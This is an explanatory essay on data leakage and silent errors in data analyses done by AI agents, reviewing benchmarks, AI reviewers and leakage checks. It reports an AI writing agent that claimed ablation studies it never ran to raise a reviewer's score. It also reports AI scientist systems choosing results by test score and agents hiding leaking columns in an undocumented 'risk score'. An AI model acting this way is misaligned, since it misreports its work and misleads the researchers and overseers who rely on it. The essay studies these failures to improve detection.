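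One case concerns how quickly the asteroid Didymos faded after an impact. The data contain 27 brightness measurements and mark the 21 that the authors used. A weighted fit to those 21 gives a fading rate of 0.0579 magnitudes a day, at which the asteroid returns to its earlier brightness after 23.7 days. An agent that fitted all 27 would probably get a different rate, and could still report that rate accurately in its claim.

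The evaluator therefore scores the artifacts (the program, results, figure and claims) separately from the links between them. To score result fidelity, it reruns the agent's program and compares the output with an independent calculation, checking the quantity estimated, the unit of analysis, the type of method, the value and the uncertainty. Result-claim consistency measures only whether the claims agree with the agent's own results, so it is close to a conclusion-consistency check. Software does most of the scoring. A language model helps match paraphrased claims but can't override a failed numerical check.

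Consistency checks do catch some errors, as in another case, about how many orders food-delivery workers complete in extreme heat. The data store each estimate and its confidence limits on a logarithmic scale, so the agent has to convert all three to percentages with 100(eˣ − 1). The right answer for lunchtime on the hottest days is 18.0% more orders, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.6% to 23.6%. An agent that converts only the estimate can still state this result correctly in its conclusion, while its results file gives the interval as roughly 0.12 to 0.21. A grader would catch the mismatch by comparing the conclusion with the results file, but not by comparing it with a reference answer.

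To score a whole analysis, Liu and colleagues trace each claim back to the data along a support path. Every item on the path, whether an artifact or a link, has a score s between 0 and 1. The computation behind a claim c then scores

S_comp(c) = max over accepted paths p of [ min over items z in p of s(z) ].

Under the weakest-link rule, a path's score is the minimum of its step scores, so good work later in the chain can't make up for an earlier mistake. If an analyst selects the wrong customers (0.2) and does the next three steps perfectly (1.0 each), the path scores 0.2, even though the average is 0.8.

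Taking the maximum allows for alternative methods. The benchmark's curators list acceptable methods for each case in advance, and the agent gets credit for its best complete path. If its work scores 0.3 against the authors' method and 0.9 against an approved alternative, it gets 0.9. It can't combine partial credit from different paths. If an agent uses an unlisted method, experts review it and, if they accept it, add it to the list and rescore the work.

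The figure has its own support path. The claim's final score is the lowest of three scores, for the computational path, the visual path and the claim's accuracy. This design keeps much of the openness that makes consistency checks attractive, but it requires a working reference analysis for every question.

### What a pass was worth

Liu and colleagues tested 11 configurations, each a model with a particular setting, such as reasoning effort. Ten completed all 100 cases, for 1,000 attempts, and the agent's program ran successfully in 718. Result fidelity failed in 49.3% of those runs, but result-claim consistency failed in only 8.6%. The claims agreed with the results in 91.8% of runs with faithful results and 91.0% of runs with unfaithful ones.

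Converted into whole runs, these percentages give the following table.

| | Claims agree with results | Claims disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful result | 334 | 30 | 364 |
| Unfaithful result | 322 | 32 | 354 |
| Total | 656 | 62 | 718 |

Passing the conclusion-consistency check barely changes the chance that a result is faithful. Of all 718 runs, 364 (50.7%) had faithful results, compared with 334 of the 656 that passed (50.9%). The pass rate was 91.8% for runs with faithful results and 91.0% for the rest. Failing the check is also only weak evidence that a result is unfaithful, since 30 of the 62 runs that failed (48%) had faithful results.

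The difference between the two pass rates could easily be due to chance. With 718 runs, the margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points, and accounting for the repeated use of the same 100 cases would widen it. About three quarters of the runs came from two closely related models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Even if the true gap were five points in the check's favour, a pass would raise the chance of a faithful result only to about 52%.

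Comparing the figure with the results was more useful. The two agreed in 97.3% of runs with faithful results and 82.2% of runs with unfaithful ones. A pass raises the chance of a faithful result to 55%, and a failure lowers it to about 13%. This is possibly because some programs draw the figure directly from the data, so a mistake in the results file doesn't carry over to it. If so, the figure is a partial second calculation, whereas the agent writes its claims by reading the output of the first.

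The pattern also holds within individual configurations. These are the four whose programs ran in every case.

| Configuration | Result fidelity | Result-claim consistency | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 68.2% | 93.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 69.8% | 91.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high effort | 64.7% | 90.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, extra-high effort | 64.8% | 88.9% | 11.0% |

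The highest consistency score of all, 97.9%, went to GPT-5.6 at low effort, which had a result fidelity of 47.2% and no strict successes. (That consistency score must leave out the 12% of cases in which its program failed, although Liu and colleagues state that failures count as zero.)

Strict success requires a program that runs, full support for every required claim, no unsupported main claims, and a figure that meets fixed criteria. A faulty figure is enough to fail, so the best strict success rate, 18.0%, doesn't mean that the other 82% of conclusions were wrong.

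Of the 936 attempts without strict success, 30.1% produced no working program or left out a required file. Another 48.2% first went wrong in selecting or transforming the data, 11.9% in computing the result, and 9.8% after that. Among the failed attempts that did produce a working program and all required files, about 86% therefore first went wrong upstream, in handling the data or computing the result.

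Liu and colleagues found a wider gap between claims and their support in harder cases. For GPT-5.6-Sol at extra-high effort, every claim had full numerical support in 43.9% of cases that required few numerical results, but in only 30.8% of cases that required many. A score for the claims themselves hardly changed.

### What kinds of error SCIRIGOR covers

These numbers cover all kinds of upstream errors in analyses of single figures. Liu and colleagues planted no data leakage, and recomputing a published figure is a different task from predicting which customers will leave next month.

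The benchmark would also miss some errors that matter for churn, because much of the joining and cleaning is done before the agent receives the data. In the food-delivery case, the agent starts from the output of a regression that the authors had already run, so neither the agent nor the evaluator could detect a bad join in the raw order records. The benchmark also uses the authors' own analysis as its reference, so an agent that reproduced a leak in their code would count as faithful. Similarly, when journal staff reran the civil war analysis, their results matched and the leak remained.

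The 49.3% may also include defensible choices that nobody had listed, because "unfaithful" means that a result departs from the authors' analysis and from every approved alternative.

Still, the near-equal pass rates are indirect evidence about leakage. They show almost no tendency for agents that mishandle data to also write careless claims, even though many of the errors are the agents' own mistakes. A leak that was already in the customer table is even less likely to show in the claims, because the agent didn't introduce it.

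Newer models will probably get more results right, which would raise the starting figure of 50.7% but wouldn't by itself make the check more informative.

### Wrong answers from code that runs

Other studies confirm that agents often return wrong results without any error message, although they don't measure whether the conclusions fit those results. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results. It scored zero on 580 of 1,054 data tasks, and in 405 of those 580 (69.8%) it returned a normal-looking but wrong answer.

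One of these errors was a fan-out join. The agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it joined the tables without specifying which rows belonged together. Each of the five rows in one table matched all five in the other, so the result had 25 rows. In another task, a join silently dropped a whole year of data.

Yan and colleagues built a system that rejects such a join unless the agent specifies how the rows pair up or confirms that it wants every combination. With this and several other checks, the share of delivered answers that were wrong because of a bad transformation fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. It is easier for software to detect that five rows have become 25 than to check whether the agent chose the right customers or the right year.

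*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) found a similar problem with data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In the worst of four set-ups, 46 of the 71 programs that ran (64.8%) gave a wrong answer, and 39 of those 46 had filtered the data wrongly. In the best set-up, there were almost no filtering errors, but 18 of 87 answers (20.7%) were still wrong, mostly because of a wrong unit or a table of the wrong shape.

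Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, studied database queries, the step where bad joins occur. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 500 questions about a fictional supply business whose database had eight tables. The model wrote an SQL query for each question, and they ran it on an Oracle database and compared the output with that of an expert's query.

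| Outcome | Without column names | With column names and automatic corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 11 | 313 |
| Ran, wrong answer | 1 | 174 |
| Failed with an error | 488 | 13 |

When the model wasn't given the column names, it guessed them. The database rejected nearly every query, so almost all the failures were obvious. Supplying the names made the system far more useful, but 174 of the remaining 187 failures were silent, and checking only that the code ran would not have caught them.

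Mishra and colleagues estimate from the output that 60–70% of the silent errors came from grouping or totalling at the wrong level, such as leaving out a column the query should group by. Another 15–20%, or about 26 to 35 queries, came from joining tables on the wrong keys, and the remaining 15–20% came from dropping or reversing a filter. These are rough estimates, and a wrong total can also be a symptom of a bad join.

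The errors were concentrated in complex questions, many of which need several tables. Accuracy was 96% on simple questions, 95% on medium ones and 40.7% on complex ones. Whenever the model's result differed from the expert's, Mishra and colleagues told it that the result was wrong and let it try again with hints, such as how many rows to expect. According to the paper, this corrected none of the 174 wrong results. A stronger model might do better with the same hints, but outside a benchmark nobody has the expert's result to show when a retry is needed.

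### Verifiers that can query the data

Since a grader can learn so little from the conclusion, it could examine each step of the work instead. A process reward model is a language model trained to read an agent's steps one at a time and score each. Developers use the scores to choose among several attempts or to train the agent. Qiu and colleagues tested six such models on data analysis, most of them built for mathematics or general reasoning.

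The main test was DABStep, a set of 450 questions about financial data. An agent attempted each question 16 times, and each verifier picked the attempt it scored highest. Majority voting was a baseline.

| Method of choosing among 16 attempts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Six general process reward models | 23.6% to 34.2% |
| Language model as judge | 36.9% |
| Majority vote | 38.0% |
| The agent's own model as verifier | 39.8% |
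| DataPRM | 40.9% |

All six general models did worse than counting votes. Some also got worse when they had more attempts to choose from. One fell from 29.6% with four attempts to 24.0% with 16, apparently because the larger pool contained more wrong answers that looked right.

Qiu and colleagues trace this to two faults. The general models missed silent errors because they judged the text of the code and its output without checking the data. They also penalized harmless errors. For example, an agent often guesses a column name, gets an error message, looks up the right name and continues, but the general models tended to treat the failed guess as fatal. The low scores in the table reflect both faults, so they don't show how many silent errors the models missed.

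DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues' model, addresses both. Before scoring a step, it can write and run its own code, inspect the data files and ask other models about documents or images. It gives a correct step 1, a recoverable error 0.5 and an error that ruins the analysis 0. Qiu and colleagues trained it on more than 7,000 examples whose steps another language model had scored. A human check of 100 of those scores confirmed 86.

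DataPRM beat majority voting by 2.9 percentage points, or about 13 of the 450 questions. Only part of that gain comes from access to the data, since DataPRM also had training on data analysis that the general models lacked. A comparison of stripped-down versions separates the two effects better. When choosing among four attempts, a verifier that could write code over several turns but not run it against the data scored 34.0%. Access to the data raised this to 36.7%, or 12 more questions. With 16 attempts, access raised the score from 38.9% to 39.8%, or only four more questions.

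So being able to query the data helped only modestly. A verifier with access still has to come up with the right query. For example, it can easily count the rows before and after a join, but it will do so only if it has identified the join as a possible source of error.

The tests also leave out the errors that matter most for churn. Qiu and colleagues removed machine-learning tasks from their second benchmark and left model training and prediction for future work. DataPRM's results therefore cover wrong filters, totals and charts, and don't measure how well it would recognise a leaking column.

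### Leakage in pipelines written by AI

The evidence on leakage itself is mostly examples. Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026), in *SEMPIPES*, looked at published code from AIDE and CatDB, two systems that write machine-learning pipelines. They point to three pipelines from each system that combine the training and test data before preprocessing them. They didn't search systematically, so these six examples can't show how often leakage occurs. A proper count is difficult because few benchmarks publish the code that agents write.

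Ovcharenko and colleagues suspect that the models learned this habit from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Contestants receive the test inputs in advance and want the best score on that test, so processing the training and test data together can make sense there. A company that wants to make predictions about next month's customers doesn't have their data in advance. The habit is often harmless, as in Roth's scaling experiments, but it is serious when the preprocessing uses the outcome, as it did in the civil war papers.

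*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of damage. The paper's agent enters Kaggle contests by writing a solution and repeatedly revising it, keeping changes that raise its score on validation data, which is training data set aside for this purpose. In one contest, about passengers on a fictional spaceship, the agent created input columns from the outcome it was supposed to predict.

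| Accuracy | Before improvement | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 0.819 | 0.868 |
| Test data | 0.803 | 0.734 |

Validation accuracy rose by about five percentage points while test accuracy fell by seven. An agent that reported only the validation scores could have concluded, consistently with those scores, that its changes had improved the model. The contest's separate test data exposed the error because the new columns needed the outcomes, which were hidden in that data.

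Nam and colleagues added a leakage checker to prevent this. Before any solution runs, a language model extracts the code that prepares the data, checks it for leakage and rewrites it if it finds any. In one example from the spaceship contest, the agent had filled in missing ages and spending with medians calculated from the training and test data together. The corrected code used only the training data. Because the checker reads code, it can detect a step that uses the outcome or the test data. A column like the retention-call flag would be harder to catch, because the code doesn't show when the company fills it in. Nam and colleagues demonstrate the checker on examples but give no detection or false-alarm rate.

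Agents may also leak when their instructions forbid it. In August runs by Bao and colleagues, an older DeepSeek model chose leaking columns in 9 of 10 runs despite such instructions, and GPT-4o did so in 4 of 10. These runs are weaker evidence than the September ones because Bao and colleagues no longer have the full logs. In September, the same kind of instruction, to use only information available at admission, ended the leakage in two current models. Bao and colleagues also describe an agent that combined leaking columns into an undocumented "risk score", a name that would look normal in a report on which patients are likely to die.

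Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often written conclusions from matched clean and leaked analyses pass a grader's conclusion-consistency check. Researchers already know how to make such pairs of analyses, as in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*.

The closest experiment is in medicine. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight types of clinical error in records of an AI agent working with patients' electronic health records, then had language models judge both the faulty and correct versions. The judges needed to see what the health record system had returned to the agent to detect errors that the final answer could hide. Reading the agent's reasoning helped little, and judges that specialised in medicine weren't necessarily better.

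## Tests of reviewers given the paper, the logs or the code

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much a reviewer of machine-learning research gains from seeing the logs and code as well as the paper. Data leakage is one of the four faults it studied.

The research came from two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. These programs carry out a whole project, from the first idea to the written paper.

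### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts some rows and rejects the rest. For instance, it might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to build a model that learns the rule from examples.

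**Data leakage.** The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels to find out whether the systems used test data in training. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every reversed label and score 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels.

Six of 40 runs scored above the limit, three of them at 100%. Luo and colleagues traced these scores to the systems testing their models on part of the data, or on new data the systems had made up, which some of the resulting papers didn't mention. They concluded that neither system used the test data during training.

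If a paper reports a score of 100% and the best earlier score was 80%, those scores support the conclusion that its method is better. The paper should therefore pass a conclusion-consistency check, even though the two scores come from different data.

The test could also have missed a moderate leak. Several runs scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and a leak that raised one of those scores to 65% would have stayed below the limit.

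Each system rates its own experiments and picks one to develop or report. To test whether the systems used test scores to choose, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their training and validation scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst one. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before.

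| System | Chose the best experiment, before | After reversal | Chose the worst experiment, before | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Neither system trained on the test data, but both chose what to report after seeing the test scores. Roth planted the same fault by picking whichever of ten models scored best on the test data. However, a complete reversal is an extreme case, and the experiment doesn't measure how much choosing this way inflates a typical reported score.

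**Unsuitable benchmarks.** The systems also had to choose four test datasets from a list of 20. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82.4% of the time, whatever the order. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best published score for each dataset, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't.

**Misused metrics.** Given two equally valid measures of accuracy, neither system seemed to pick the one that made its results look better. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.

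### What the logs and code added

For each fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the fault, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. Its instructions named the fault and gave rules for recognising it.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
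|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44% | 30% |

Adding the logs and code helped most with leakage. From the paper alone, the model flagged 47% of the leaking projects and 56% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the logs and code, it flagged 83% of the leaking projects and 22% of the clean ones.

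The second reviewer passes 78% of clean projects and 17% of leaking ones, a ratio of 4.6. If 60% of projects are clean, a project that passes this review has an 87% chance of being clean. Passing SCIRIGOR's conclusion-consistency check hardly changed the chance that a project was clean.

A flag is less informative when leaks are rare. If 10 of 100 projects leaked, this reviewer would flag about eight of them and about 20 of the clean ones, so roughly 70% of its flags would be wrong.

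The way the researchers created the leaks probably exaggerates the difference between the two conditions. They changed the code by hand so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. They describe no change to the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no trace of the leak, and no reviewer could have done better than chance from the text alone. A real leak would usually at least raise the score reported in the paper.

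Adding the test data to the training data is also one of the easiest leaks to see in code, and a column like the retention-call flag would be much harder to find. Because the second condition adds the logs and the code together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### A leak that only the code could confirm

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend a total of 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). The AI reviewers could open the manuscript, the supplementary files and any submitted code, which 74% of the papers had.

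One of the papers describes a method for predicting how proteins interact. The method starts with a network of known interactions and adds interactions predicted by another model. The manuscript presents this step as a remedy for incomplete data but doesn't specify which protein pairs the predictions are for. Gemini 3.0 Pro found in the code that the program made predictions for the pairs in the test data, added them to the network, and then tested the model on the same pairs.

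The expert who assessed this criticism read the code and confirmed the leak. The expert also found a second fault, which Gemini had missed. Another program in the same collection used test scores to decide which version of the model to keep, although validation data were available.

GPT-5.2 found a similar fault in what appears to be the same paper. The main program had no validation data and chose its model by test score. It stored that score in a variable called `best_valid_f1`, so someone skimming the code could mistake it for a validation score.

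The paper reported improvements of 7.7% to 13.0% over the strongest earlier method, and its claim that its method is better follows from those figures. The review study doesn't show how much of the improvement was real, because the scientists judged the criticisms without rerunning the analyses.

In 28 comments, the scientists named code reading as a strength of the AI reviewers. One admitted to rarely checking code because it takes too long. One paper reported that a wearable health monitor could take up to 800 readings a second, but Gemini found that the code paused for half a second after each reading, which limits it to about two a second.

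However, AI reviewers with all this material still made more mistakes than the best human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct |
|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% |

One common mistake was to claim that a paper lacked something it contained. Claude, for example, objected that a study of air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in its data, though the paper described the correction and gave the equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models losing track of what they have read across many files. Giving a reviewer more files can therefore cause false criticisms as well as help it find real errors. The study can't show which effect is larger for leakage, because it didn't test the same reviewers without the code and its error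 rates cover criticisms of every kind.

### When the paper discloses enough

Reviewers can sometimes spot likely data leakage from the paper alone. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six language models a 2021 paper on recognising people's gestures from drone video, for use in rescues. The paper reported 99% accuracy. All six judged the evaluation split faulty, because the same people had probably appeared in both the training and the test data.

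They could work this out because the paper disclosed the relevant facts. Only six people had performed the gestures, and the test data made up 10% of the samples. If each person contributed about equally, one person would account for about 17% of the samples, so it would be hard to make a 10% test set without splitting someone's samples between the training and test data. The paper also showed accuracy rising almost identically on the training and test data, to 99.47% and 99.09%, whereas a model usually does noticeably worse on people it has never seen.

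One of the six, GLM-5, pointed out a second fault in the text. The researchers wrote that they kept the version of their model with the highest test accuracy.

This result is compatible with Luo and colleagues' because the gesture paper described enough of its method to reveal the fault, while the papers with planted leaks probably didn't mention the leaks.

Varga's single case can't show how reliable the models are. Varga asked them directly whether the procedure was free from data leakage and told them to examine the evaluation protocol and the accuracy curves. Varga included no sound paper for comparison, so a model that objects to everything would have done just as well. False alarms are a real possibility, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 56% of clean projects when it had only the paper.

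The agreement among the six models makes a false alarm somewhat less likely. If six reviewers each independently flagged 56% of clean papers, all six would flag the same clean paper about 3% of the time. Language models tend to share mistakes, though, so the true figure would be higher. Newer models may also raise fewer false alarms, and including a few sound papers in the test would have shown whether they do.

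The leak is still an inference, which Varga calls the most plausible explanation of the published results. At least one model, DeepSeek-V3, reasoned that the researchers had "likely" split the samples at random but then wrote in its answer that they had stated this.

### Reviewers who can't see the experiments

A paper's text is no help to a reviewer if it describes experiments that never took place. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, changes the code until the results improve, and writes a new paper. During development, an AI reviewer sometimes criticized a draft for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to measure its contribution. The writing agent often responded by reporting ablation studies that had not been run, and the review score went up.

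Miyai and colleagues concluded that current AI reviewers can't detect a mismatch between a paper and its experiments, because the reviewers mainly read the text. Miyai and colleagues base this on what they observed while developing their system, and they give no detection rate. Their conclusion doesn't apply to the AI reviewers in the *Nature* study, which could open the code.

Miyai and colleagues generated six papers from each of three starting papers and had an AI reviewer score them. In one group, they chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims.

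Rerunning the code would expose an invented result, but the system also made an error that a rerun would repeat. Its task was to distinguish images of familiar things from those of unfamiliar things. The test program processed the images in batches, and by convention each batch contained only one of the two kinds. The coding agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's result using statistics from the whole batch. Since every image in a batch had the same correct answer, the adjustment leaked information about that answer and produced false gains.

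This is leakage in effect, because in real use the two kinds of image would arrive mixed together. A reviewer who read only the new method would see an ordinary adjustment. Recognising the fault also requires knowing how the test program fills its batches. Miyai and colleagues knew the field well enough to notice, and found no method that leaked test data in the three papers they released.

### Newer models and false alarms

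Two tests with newer models measured detection more systematically by planting known errors in real papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included faulty equations, inconsistent numbers, misreported citations, and contradictions between a paper's methods and results. The researchers tested twelve AI reviewing systems on the altered papers and on clean copies.

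The choice of model made the largest difference. Given a one-sentence prompt to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

Tools helped when they gave the model an ability it lacked, such as running calculations. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone and 91.1% as an agent that could run calculations. For mathematical errors, the rates were 55.0% and 71.4%. These comparisons rest on about 45 errors of each type, so the margins of error are wide.

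Looking up the cited papers had a clearer effect. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built to always look them up, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to already know the literature.

On the clean copies, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 22% for leakage with logs and code, because Zubeldia and colleagues assessed individual objections and counted only clear-cut ones, whereas the 22% is the share of clean projects flagged for leakage.

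Their detection rates don't carry over to leakage either. Every error was planted in the paper's text, where it conflicted with another passage, a calculation or a cited source, but a leak may not cause any such conflict.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting information from a paper. In one case, Litvak removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they had measured, and no system flagged that either was missing.

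Upstream errors also often appear as omissions. An analyst who doesn't realise that a column contains later data has no reason to write down when the company recorded it, so a reviewer has to notice that the date is missing and ask for it.

Someone has to check the answers, so a reviewer can't solve the problem by asking about everything. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors. Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

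Neither test includes leakage as a separate category. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which planted methodological flaws in 100 research proposals, leaves leakage to a future version. Of the tests described here, only Luo and colleagues' reports both detection and false-alarm rates for leakage, and its reviewer was a lightweight model from 2025.

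## Checks on the data and the pipeline, and what each one misses

A reviewer usually finds a leak only after thinking to look for one. An automatic check runs on every analysis, but it catches only the kinds of fault its designer planned for. Some checks run when a company records its data, others when an analyst writes code or builds the inputs, and others only after the predicted outcomes have happened.

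### Separating learning from predicting

Kaufman and colleagues propose to prevent leakage in two stages. While collecting the data, the company tags each item with the predictions it can legitimately be used for, usually by recording when the item became known. The analyst then maintains a learn-predict separation, which means that each case may contain only inputs that are legitimate for predicting its own outcome, and the training data may contain only information that is legitimate for predicting every case in the test set.

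For the telephone company, the first condition rules out the retention-call flag and the June logins, because neither was available on 1 June. The second rules out the random split of monthly rows, because the training rows included the June outcomes of customers in the test set.

Claudia Perlich, one of Kaufman's co-authors, gives another example in the Data Skeptic interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*. An online shop wanted to predict who would buy jewellery from what people had bought in other categories. The model ranked people who had bought nothing else as the best prospects. But the database included only people who had bought something, so anyone with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the error, because those data come from the same database. Using timestamps to predict next month's purchases from everything bought so far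 removes it.

The method depends on someone recording the times. Perlich points out that analysts often receive second-hand data, such as a table of each customer's total spending per category, from which nobody can recover the order of events. Analysts can then only look for indirect signs of leakage. In a contest to detect breast cancer from medical images, her team added the patient's ID number to the model. The ID should have been useless, but performance rose by about 30%, which showed the team that something was wrong with the data. The ID numbers fell into four groups because the organisers had pooled data from four places, including a screening centre with very little cancer and a treatment centre with a lot. Even without the ID, the model could probably distinguish the places by the grey levels of their images.

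Newer systems still use tagging. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* labels every input with the earliest time a model may use it, so an auditor can check each input separately. But a tag is only a person's claim about a column, and a wrong tag can let a leaking column through.

### Reading the code and refusing invalid calls

Static analysis examines code without running it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a check for notebooks, the documents in which many analysts mix code, results and comments. The check follows each variable through the code to see whether information from the test data reaches the training step. Yang and colleagues ran it on a large collection of public notebooks and found that leakage was common, often along paths that are tedious to trace by hand.

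The check covers three faults, and one short program used as an example contains all of them:

- **Preprocessing leakage.** The program picks the most useful half of the columns using every row, and only then splits the data.
- **Overlap leakage.** It fits one of its two models to the whole table, including the test rows.
- **Multi-test leakage.** It scores both models on the same test data and keeps the winner.

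Roth reports that this method is 92.9% accurate. A later tool, NBLyzer, labels data as training, test, mixed or unknown and tracks the labels through the code. On 2,111 Kaggle notebooks, 93% of its warnings were correct, but this precision figure doesn't show how many leaks it missed.

Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector 2.0*, built the 2022 method into a popular code editor, where it highlights the faulty line and offers a correction. They relied on the earlier figure for detection accuracy rather than measuring it again. They tried the tool on 31 files and with three student volunteers, who liked it.

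The tool's corrections need more care than its warnings. For preprocessing leakage, the tool moves the split before the column selection. In the paper's printed example, however, the new line splits a table that doesn't exist yet and stores the outputs in the wrong order. For multi-test leakage, the tool inserts a call to `load_test_data()`, which is a placeholder. The analyst has to supply the new test data, since a code editor can't. Truong and colleagues warn that the quick fixes may need manual checking.

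Static analysis finds a leak after the analyst has written it, whereas Roth's software blocks the offending step from running. It reduces a machine-learning workflow to eight operations, including `split`, `fit`, `evaluate` and `assess`. When `split` divides a table, the software fingerprints the contents of each part and registers that part as training, validation or test data. `fit` rejects any data that is unregistered or marked as test data. An analyst can call `evaluate` on the validation data as often as she likes, but she can call `assess` only once on a given test set, even if she changes the model.

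The fingerprints protect the data only from the split onwards. Roth gives this example of a leak that passes:

```python
df['feat'] = derived_from_target(df)
s = ml.split(df, target="y", seed=42)
```

The software treats `df` as just a table, so it gives the leaking column a valid registration along with the rest. Roth lists selecting columns before the split among the workflows that the software rejects. By the same reasoning, though, that workflow should also pass if the analyst selects the columns with other software and then splits the reduced table.

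Roth also names ways around the single final test. Re-splitting the same data with a new random seed produces new fingerprints, so `assess` works again. Restarting the session clears the register, which matters for AI agents because they may start a new session for every attempt. Roth proposes an experiment, with about 25 students in each group, to test whether the software reduces leakage in code that people write, but has not run it. Roth says the system would be "correct but practically inert" if the experiment showed no reduction.

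Neither approach can check whether a random split suits the data. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) describes a dataset in which the port, berth and mooring date together almost determine the outcome. After a random split of the rows, 97% of the test berthings shared this combination with a row in the training set. Keeping each group of related rows on the same side of the split prevents this, but the joined table doesn't always contain the columns that define the groups. Software can also search for nearly identical rows, but as *bioLeak* notes, someone has to decide which columns to compare and how similar two rows must be to count as a match.

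*A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* recommends testing a split by scoring the model under both a random split and a split by time. A large gap between the scores suggests that the random split is leaking. For the telephone company, the model scored 0.82 under the random split and 0.50 under the split by time. But this test works only if each month has its own outcome. In the faulty version of that analysis, all twelve of a customer's rows had the same label, `left_in_june`. Training on the earlier months and testing on the later ones would put every customer's label in the training data, and the two scores would be similar.

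### Cutting off the data before joining them

*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* turns its condition on timing into a procedure called LEAP, which acts while the analyst builds the inputs. LEAP first removes every record later than the cutoff t from each source table, and only then joins the tables:

S₁^(≤t) ⋈ S₂^(≤t),

where S₁ and S₂ are the sources and ⋈ means a join. It then checks the result. For each student i and each group of inputs g, it records the time of the latest record that the code read,

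T_(i,g) = max { τ(r) : the code reads r to compute g },

and stops the run if T_(i,g) is later than t. In the telephone company's login query, a login on 12 June would give a T of 12 June. That is after the prediction date of 1 June, so the run would stop before producing a score.

The study tested LEAP on public records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The data cover 32,593 cases, each a student on one run of a course, and the task is to predict who will pass. After the first week, a random forest had an AUC of 0.715 under LEAP. When the researchers deliberately let in later records, the AUC rose to 0.967. Later assessment records alone brought it to 0.962, so almost all of the inflation came from submissions and grades that didn't exist yet.

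The leaking model appeared to predict better after one week than the best legitimate model did after eight, which reached 0.860. A university that believed the leaking model's score might contact students in week two based on a model that is much weaker than it looks. The researchers deliberately planted a severe leak, so these gaps don't show how much an accidental leak would inflate a score.

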